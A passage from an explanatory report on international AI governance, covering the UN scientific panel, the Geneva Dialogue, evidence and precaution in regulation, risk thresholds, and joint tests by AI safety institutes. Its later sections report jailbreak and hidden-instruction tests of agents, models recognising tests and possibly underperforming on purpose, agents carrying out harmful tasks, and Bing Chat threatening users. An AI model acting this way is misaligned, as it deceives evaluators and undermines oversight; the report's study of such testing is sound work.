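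The two reports are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are members of the UN Panel. The panel also cites the February 2026 report as its source on developers' goodwill and on the fragmentation of governance, so on those points governments have roughly one finding rather than two.

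### What governments did with the report in Geneva

The UN Panel presented its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first time all UN members had met specifically to discuss AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns in EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

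Delegations had five days to read the report between its publication and the meeting. The UN's page has the full text in English and French, but only the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

People and organisations had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop and govern AI themselves. Most other groups ranked safety first.

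The outcome document is a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. Resolution 79/325 gives the co-chairs the job of drafting it and does not ask governments to adopt it. A digest in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs observed "emerging convergence":

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks
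- the divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

None of these refers to the panel's report, and none concerns safety tests, thresholds or loss of control.

One of the panel's findings does appear in the summary. The panel had written that the AI divide is about the capacity to influence AI development and not just about access, and the co-chairs called for "capacity, not access alone". The report more likely supported something many governments already wanted than gave them the idea, because China had asked the panel in February, before its members had met, to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

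Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns reached a similar view from the governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not. They found "very little" in the statements about a forum to stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology.

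Governments in Geneva neither accepted nor rejected the panel's findings. They will have to take a clearer position at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, where the panel's next annual report is due. The co-chairs of that meeting must hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

### Line-by-line approval in the climate panel

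The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, gives governments far more say. Scientists write long chapters and revise them after comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and approve a Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each sentence.

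| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | Two UN bodies; member governments set the work programme |
| Who picks the experts | Governments nominate the advisory panel; the chair leads a separate writing team | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects |
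| What governments may change | Nothing; their nominees comment on a draft | Nothing; they give views to the co-chairs | The wording of the summary, within what the chapters support |
| How the text treats disagreement | Writers describe rival positions | "Broad consensus", without endorsement of every point | Authors use defined terms for confidence and likelihood; governments can put objections on record |
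| How often it appears | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs | Full assessments every five to eight years, with special reports between them |

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, since its delegates agreed to the wording. Climate negotiators can start from an agreed text and spend their time on how to respond. But a government can also use the process to remove findings it dislikes. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, delegates deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, a sensitive subject in treaty talks at the time. The figures remained in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

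The same procedure would probably work badly for AI at the moment. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a consensus rule would give those two governments close to a veto over how the summary describes their companies. The American delegation, which opposed the panel's existence, might well object to a sentence about developers setting their own thresholds.

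Speed is another difficulty, as the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. According to the UN Panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A summary that took even two years to agree would therefore describe models that few people still used. Approval also would not produce better data, because AI experts need results that companies hold, whereas climate scientists can use measurements from public weather stations and satellites.

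Governments do not help draft the two AI assessments, so the assessments can be produced faster and can be frank about companies and states. But no government has agreed to any of their findings, so a government can nominate an adviser, welcome the report and later reject its conclusions without contradicting itself. This is a weakness for the Bletchley agenda, in which each country is supposed to build its policy "in light of" risks that governments have identified together.

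As a compromise, governments could approve one page of headline findings each year and leave the rest to the scientists. The common understandings due in 2027 could develop into something like that, although under resolution 79/325 they are an agreement about governance priorities, not about what the evidence shows.

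## When governments should act on incomplete evidence

Both groups of experts leave governments to decide how certain a danger must be before they regulate, but they describe the evidence dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues see risks both in waiting and in acting early, since early rules may prove ineffective or even harmful. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its summary, warns only of the danger of delay. A minister who read only the UN summary would probably be more willing to act early.

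The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". The reasons it gives are all ways to get better evidence, such as harder tests, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and incident reports after release.

In Seoul, ministers had already acknowledged the need to "gather more empirical data with regard to certain risks" and, in the same sentence, the need for "empirically grounded, proactive measures" on capabilities that could result in severe risks (paragraph W3 of their statement, in the copy from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources). They joined the two needs with "at the same time", so a government can't fairly cite W3 as a reason to postpone every measure until the data are in. But they did not say how much data a proactive measure requires. "Empirically grounded" and "proactive" conflict if only harm that has already happened counts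 as empirical evidence, but not if test results showing what a model can do also count. The reference to capabilities suggests that ministers meant to include such results.

### The case for strong evidence first

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in the firm's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what existing computer systems make possible. For example, restricting a model that gives instructions for making a poison achieves little if a search engine gives the same instructions.

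California Governor Gavin Newsom took a similar position in September 2024. He vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future risks from advanced models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. That month he also asked three academics to report on how the state should govern the technology.

The record of early regulation gives this side some support. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 paper, notes that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies in a way that does more good than harm. Rules can also become outdated as AI changes. Some governments base duties on the computing power that a developer uses to train a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which may make such rules less effective.

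The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more careful version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially if a government could invest in resilience instead. Resilience means a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, for example through better-protected power and water systems. Such investments also protect against ordinary attackers, so they are worth making even if the AI danger never appears.

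The main argument against waiting for more evidence is that the evidence itself is biased. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several reasons. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in February 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they catch openly abusive statements about a group more often than subtle bias. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

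Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also find a conflict of interest in the AI debate. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies.

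The history shows that demands for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that they always are. Tobacco and oil companies played down dangers for which evidence already existed. For some AI risks, decisive evidence may not exist yet, even inside AI companies. A company's conflict of interest is a reason to check its argument, but the argument may still be right.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments that US agencies received on 40 AI rules and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies dominate public comments with technical material. However, the study counted citations in public comments, so it could not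 measure private lobbying or who paid for the research. The result is also compatible with the complaint about selective disclosure, since the companies that know most about the models are in the group that cites least.

### The case for precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle would shift the burden of proof. *Regulating AI* (2026) defines the principle as requiring a technology's promoters to show that its benefits justify its spread, so critics would no longer have to prove harm first.

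The best argument for precaution is that people can often predict a harm well before they observe it. In June 2025, academics whom Newsom had asked for advice wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Besides observed harm, they would count as evidence historical comparisons, models, simulations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This answers Newsom's demand for empirical policy by broadening the definition of "empirical".

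AI companies have taken precautions without proof that they were needed. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. By May, it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same that year. A government that takes a low-burden precaution on similar evidence is therefore asking for something that leading companies already consider reasonable.

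Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. If a government imposed a strict burden of proof by requiring such assurance before release, no developer could release a frontier model, and the public would avoid the risks but also lose the benefits. Precaution is therefore easier to defend as a moderate measure against a specific danger than as a rule for the whole technology.

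### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also begin with rules that improve the evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence.

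Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures. For example, developers would register frontier models, report on risk assessments, allow independent assessments by outside experts, report serious incidents, and document how they could shut a system down. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the EU. The EU had nine of the measures in full and five in part, while the UK and Canada each had one, a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent outside assessments. The comparison is now dated, since California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, and China and the EU have taken steps to generate more evidence.

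Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar package for California under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems, outside evaluators would check their claims, and the law would protect the evaluators and whistleblowers. They also propose adverse event reporting, in which the government collects reports of harm from AI systems after their release and looks for patterns, partly so that existing regulators can see where their powers fall short. They took no position on any particular bill.

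Bommasani was the first author of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised, but the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and Casper and colleagues allow that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. People still disagree about how much evidence should move a government from disclosure to restrictions, and neither the California experts nor Casper and colleagues say what would justify that step.

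Developers may object to the paperwork. Casper and colleagues answer that it is much less of a burden than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised some of the more demanding measures. They also address the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later, replying that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

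These rules may not produce the right evidence. Incident reports are useful for harms that are frequent and small at first, such as fraud, but they give little warning of a catastrophe that has no smaller precedents. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a required test may produce a falsely reassuring result. Governments also need people who can evaluate the disclosures, and according to the UN Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without a deadline or trigger for a decision, governments can keep putting it off while they collect more evidence.

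Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved from supporting disclosure rules to supporting restrictions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. The evidence he cites is about cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown the danger, but the tests would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind, so in those areas he is asking for precaution. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI,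 as does Casado's firm on the other side of the debate.

### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows why people can agree about a danger and still disagree about a rule. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that a harm of size H will occur with probability p, and that a rule costing C would cut the expected harm by a fraction r. The rule then prevents p × r × H of harm on average, and acting pays when:

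p × r × H > C

With C = 1, H = 100 and r = 0.5, the rule prevents an expected harm of 50p, so it is worth adopting when p is above 1/50, or 2%. In a country that hosts the AI industry, the same rule costs 4 because companies there lose sales, so the break-even probability is 4/50, or 8%. If both governments agree that p is 5%, the first should adopt the rule and the second should not.

A government can also wait a year. Assume that by then it will know for certain whether the danger is real, and that it will adopt the rule only if it is. Waiting has a price, because some of the harm may happen in the meantime. If the delay destroys a share d of the rule's protection, the expected gain from waiting is p × ((1 − d) × r × H − C), compared with p × r × H − C for acting now. Waiting is therefore better than acting now when:

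(1 − p) × C > p × d × r × H

The left side is the expected saving from not adopting a needless rule. The right side is the expected loss of protection if the danger is real. At p = 5%, the gains compared with never acting are:

| Choice | Country where the rule costs 1 | Country where the rule costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wait a year and lose 10% of the protection | 2.2 | 2.05 |
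| Wait a year and lose 50% of the protection | 1.2 | 1.05 |

The country where the rule costs little should wait if delay does little damage and act now if it does a lot. The country that hosts the industry should wait in both cases. If delay reduces the protection by 10%, waiting is better when p is below about 17% in the first country and below about 44% in the host country.

This calculation assumes that the year settles the question. If the first country learns nothing, it faces the same choice with less protection, and acting then brings 1.25 instead of 1.5. With a 10% loss from delay, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a clear answer is at least about 26%. If the chance is just 10% because companies share little, waiting is worth about 1.3, so the country should act now. But if a disclosure rule lowers the payoff by 0.1 and raises the chance to 60%, waiting with that rule is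 worth about 1.7 and is the best choice. If the rule raised the chance only to 20%, acting now would still be better.

The example also treats C as lost once the rule is in force. If a government can easily repeal a rule that proves unnecessary, acting now looks better, so an expiry date is useful in a rule based on limited evidence.

### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows p. Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". According to Bommasani and colleagues, some experts think large-scale harm from risks such as AI-aided biological attacks is decades away, while others think it could come within months. With a range that wide, the formula can't show whether a government should act. But a government that declines to estimate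 p and does nothing is still acting as if p were below the break-even point. Judging whether p is above 2% may also be easier than putting a number on it.

The rule's effect, r, is just as uncertain but gets much less attention. The UN Panel found that governments and companies rarely measure whether their AI governance works. If the rule in the example cut the harm by 10% instead of 50%, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 10%.

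The formula is also less suited to irreversible harm. It treats a 2% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 2, but a country may recover from the small loss and never from the large one. One could respond by making H enormous, but then almost any rule passes the test at almost any cost, however unlikely the harm. The effects of delay can be irreversible too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies, so a rule that arrives a year late may offer almost no protection against misuse of that model. Early rules can also be hard to undo. The California experts use the history of the internet to show that early design choices persist, and conclude that governments should consider safety early, but the same history is also a reason to avoid a badly designed first rule.

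Finally, costs and harms fall on different countries. Companies sell AI systems across borders, and the UN Panel considers developing countries especially vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage. Suppose the host country bears the whole cost of 4 but only a fifth of the harm, or 20. Its break-even probability is 4/(0.5 × 20), or 40%, while the world's is still 8%. At any probability in between, the rule would benefit the world as a whole, but the one government able to impose it on the developers has no reason of its own to do so.

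Part of the host's cost comes from losing ground to rivals. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others are not taking comparable ones. If all the host countries adopted the rule together and each one's cost fell from 4 to 1, the break-even probability for a host that bears a fifth of the harm would fall from 40% to 10%. A non-binding statement could help the hosts adopt the rule together, but only if each expected the others to act on the statement.

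## How a named risk becomes a threshold and a test

Governments can expect one another to follow a rule only if they can tell when it applies. Getting from a named risk to such a rule takes five things:

1. a threat scenario, such as an untrained person attempting a task that normally needs a specialist
2. a capability that would make the scenario more likely, such as giving instructions that a beginner can follow
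3. a test that measures the capability
4. a threshold, meaning the test result at which something has to change
5. an action, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release

Testers who skip the scenario can't interpret the score they get, and a threshold has no effect unless it triggers an action. The ministers in Seoul had roughly covered the first two of the five items for weapons and for models that evade human oversight, and left the other three for later.

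### Types of threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish several types of threshold by what they measure.

| Type | What it measures | Main advantage | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | The computing power a developer used to train the model | Easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it | Danger, since two models with the same training compute can differ in abilities and safeguards |
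| Capability threshold | What the model can do, often together with its safeguards | Developers and governments can test for it before release | Real-world harm, which also depends on who would misuse the model and what else would stop them |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | It concerns the harm itself | Both quantities, since nobody has a reliable method for estimating them |

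Schuett and colleagues also describe red lines, which are capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

People use "capability threshold" in two ways. Some take safeguards into account, so a dangerous but well-protected model stays below the threshold. Others consider only what the model can do, so the same model is above the threshold, and safeguards are the response to crossing it. Two governments could therefore get the same test results for a model and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

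The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert session at the Paris summit, cites this threshold. Participants saw little prospect of a similar number for AI soon, because frontier models are new by definition, have a short accident record and can do many different things. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people started to discuss its thresholds.

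In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 of the 379 experts they had invited. The experts were divided over what role training compute should play, but widely agreed that it should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves, and that a company should report publicly when a model exceeds one. They did not agree on what else the company should do. The researchers never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may overstate support for them.

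A government can combine these types of threshold. It could use training compute to choose which models to test, and test results to decide which of those need stronger safeguards. It could use an estimate of risk to justify where it set the capability threshold. This last step is the weakest, as the following example shows.

### Why a test result does not settle the matter

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model helps novices with a restricted task. The figures in this example are invented. The institute gives the model to 100 people and only a search engine to another 100. Thirty people succeed with the model and 18 without it, a gain of 12 percentage points. If the threshold is a gain of 10 points, the model seems to have crossed it.

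But in groups this small, chance could account for much of the gain. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.06

The standard error is 6 points, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, so it runs from about 0 to 24 points. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that hardly helps and with one that helps more than twice as much as the threshold allows.

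The next step depends on how the government wrote the rule. If developers must add safeguards unless a trial rules out a gain of 10 points, this developer has to add them. If they must do so only once a trial has shown a gain of more than 10 points, this developer can release the model as it is. The data are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A bigger trial could resolve this, but at the same success rates, the institute would need about 3,400 people in each group before the bottom of the interval rose above 10 points.

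Even if the institute knew the gain was exactly 12 points, it would not know how much harm to expect. Suppose the task is one of four steps towards doing damage, all four are equally hard, and success at one step does not affect the next. Without the model, a novice's chance of completing all four is 0.18⁴, or about 1 in 950. If the model helps equally with every step, the chance is 0.30⁴, or about 1 in 120. If it helps only with the step tested in the trial, the chance is about 1 in 570. The expected number of successes also depends on how many attempts are made. With a thousand attempts a year, it would rise from about one to about eight if the model helps with every step, and to just under two if it helps with only one.

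The 12 points also depend on how the trial was set up. If the institute switched off the model's safeguards, the figure would probably overstate the help that the public version gives. If the participants were poor at writing prompts, it could understate the help a more practised user would get. The second group had a search engine, and the same model would probably show a larger gain over a group with no help at all.

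A usable threshold has to specify a number, the comparison group, the state of the safeguards, how to treat uncertainty, and an argument that connects the task to the harm.

### What became of Seoul's promise

The Seoul ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigations, and to define the capabilities concerned (paragraph W3 of their statement, in the copy from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources). They would work with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK government again put it more strongly in its press release, announcing that countries had agreed to "develop shared risk thresholds".

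The work that followed was mostly consultation. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* took comments until 10 September 2024, and 45 participants contributed. In November, researchers presented preliminary results from the consultation and the expert survey to an OECD expert group, according to the group's meeting summary (OECD, 2025). At the Paris summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies and the EU's AI Office for the session on thresholds. The organisers wrote afterwards that the discussions had "started this urgent process". They left questions open, including what anyone should do when a model crosses a threshold. The full survey came out in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

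Governments did not agree on any thresholds in this process. The survey offers no specific threshold for them to consider and states that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". On a generous reading, the consultation and survey were groundwork for the proposals that ministers had in mind, and the ministers had promised only an "ambition". The lack of reliable ways to measure risk partly explains the absence of thresholds, and the French hosts' choice of other priorities probably does too.

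### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said in Seoul that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. The companies' part is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and South Korea's Samsung among the signatories. More companies joined later, and the UK government added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the Paris summit.

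*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the companies' main promises. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This promise goes further than anything governments undertook in Seoul, because it commits companies to a specific action. However, each company chooses its own threshold, so it could keep the promise by setting one too high for any of its models to reach.

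The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. At most twelve of the eventual 20 signatories met that deadline, because eight still had no published framework in November 2025. The exact number is less certain. According to the November 2025 update to Bengio's assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, so most appeared either in the six weeks before the summit or after it.

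The three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai, were among the eight without a framework. But according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), 17 Chinese developers had promised, in a separate set of voluntary commitments, to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout development and deployment.

In their published frameworks, companies mostly set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour. The Seoul ministers had left cybersecurity off their list of severe risks. But many companies do not explicitly link a capability to the damage it could do, which is the same gap as in the example with novices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk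 industries. The scores were low, and many of the commitments were vague. It is hard for a government to adopt a vague threshold, or for anyone to show that a company has broken one.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments made more progress on tests than on thresholds. In Seoul, leaders agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) alongside their declaration. In it, they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of public AI safety institutes like the UK's. They said that cooperation might include sharing information about models and building tests together.

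The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya is a member although it had not agreed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had agreed it but are not members in their own right. The institutes have published three joint testing exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
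|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual ability | Whether safeguards hold in different languages | Agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity |
| Leading institutes | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore and the UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks; two for cybersecurity |
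| Languages | 14 in the multilingual test | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Main result | Scores for one model differed by more than 5 points between institutes | Acceptable responses averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other | Safe behaviour averaged about 46% for one model and 23% for the other |

In their first exercise, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to work together, and *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that at least two of the three tests were probably too easy. On the mathematics test, Singapore first got 89.9%, while the US got 96.4%. The institutes compared code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and had extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the American team wrote more detailed instructions for the model and scored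 it at 82.7, against 73.3 for the British team. Because the same model's scores can differ by more than 9 points depending on how the test is run, a threshold is of little use unless everyone also agrees on the procedure.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and checked whether models would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy violations or intellectual property violations. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. One exception was privacy, where safeguards were worse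 in English than in several other languages.

The institutes also had another AI model judge the responses and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Responses often opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted the warning. Errors of this size matter for a threshold because they are larger than the 12-point gain in the example.

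The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which the user asks for something harmful, and harmless tasks that go wrong because a file contains hidden malicious instructions. The low scores only partly measure danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures, so an agent that fails for lack of skill can score as unsafe. For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on 119 tasks, changing one setting at a time to find out which of the testers' choices affect an agent's success.

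Taking part in a testing exercise did not always mean running the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but found no published record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. The paper cautions that the reports may omit such work, and that either country may have preferred its role. If the record is complete, though, a government in that position would need another country's institute, or the developer, to tell it whether a model had crossed a threshold.

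The institutes learned a lot about method from the joint tests, but the tests did not fill the gap left in Seoul. None measured help with chemical or biological weapons or the ability to escape human oversight, and none set a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

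### A new name and a first guide

In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. This may have made it easier for the US to stay involved. The American institute hosted the meeting, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it, wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

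Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the members published a list of points on which they agreed. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, these include stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting methods so that others can repeat the work, and giving estimates of uncertainty. One open question was whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. A risk model is the threat scenario at the start of the chain. A test for a dangerous capability needs one, though some tests of general performance don't.

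The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. The members advise them to define exactly what they are measuring, avoid tests on which all the leading models score about the same, and check automatic grades against human judgement. They also explain elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities, because evaluators can badly underestimate a model without it.

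The guide does not cover trials of whether a model helps people carry out a task, tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. These are most of the things a government would need to set a threshold for severe risk, though the members say they may cover some of them later and plan to cover agents next. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a companion article in which the French institute addresses this problem more directly. The institute advises evaluators to start with the decision that a test will inform and ask which results would change it.

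### The limits of testing

Some of the difficulty comes from the models, so better guidance can't fix all of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several problems that affect any threshold based on test scores.

AI models quickly outgrow the tests used to measure them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. Once the leading models all score near the top, their results no longer show which is more capable. A government that wrote such a test into a rule would have to keep replacing it and deciding which score on each new test matches the old threshold.

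Models can also memorise answers from their training data, which makes them look more capable than they are. To prevent this, evaluators increasingly keep their questions private, but that makes it harder for other governments to check their work.

The panel also warns that a model that recognises a test for dangerous capabilities could do worse on purpose, either because it was told to or by its own choice. The institutes saw a mild form of test recognition in their third exercise. In English alone, Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. Sometimes an agent carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world. The artificial tools explain many of these cases, so more realistic tests would help.

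These problems make low scores harder to trust than high ones. If a model completes a dangerous task that was not in its training data, the testers know it is capable of the task. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have prompted it badly, or it may have held back. A rule that allows a release because of a low score therefore needs more supporting evidence than one that requires safeguards because of a high score.

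Two of the remedies from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could supply that evidence. Evaluators can watch how an agent behaves in a changing environment instead of giving it a fixed set of questions, although such environments cost more to build. They can also train a separate program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. To do this with a closed model, outside evaluators would need deeper access than they usually get now.

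## How five governments turned the shared risks into rules

The Seoul ministers described two severe risks, help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, but governments never agreed on a threshold that a country could copy into its law. The EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and China have each had to decide when those risks require action. The triggers they chose include the size of a training run, a classified cyber test, a letter from an export-control office and the launch of a chatbot to the public. Only the EU and California name both risks in a law that puts duties on developers.

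### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in all EU member states. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Bletchley governments defined frontier AI in almost the same way.

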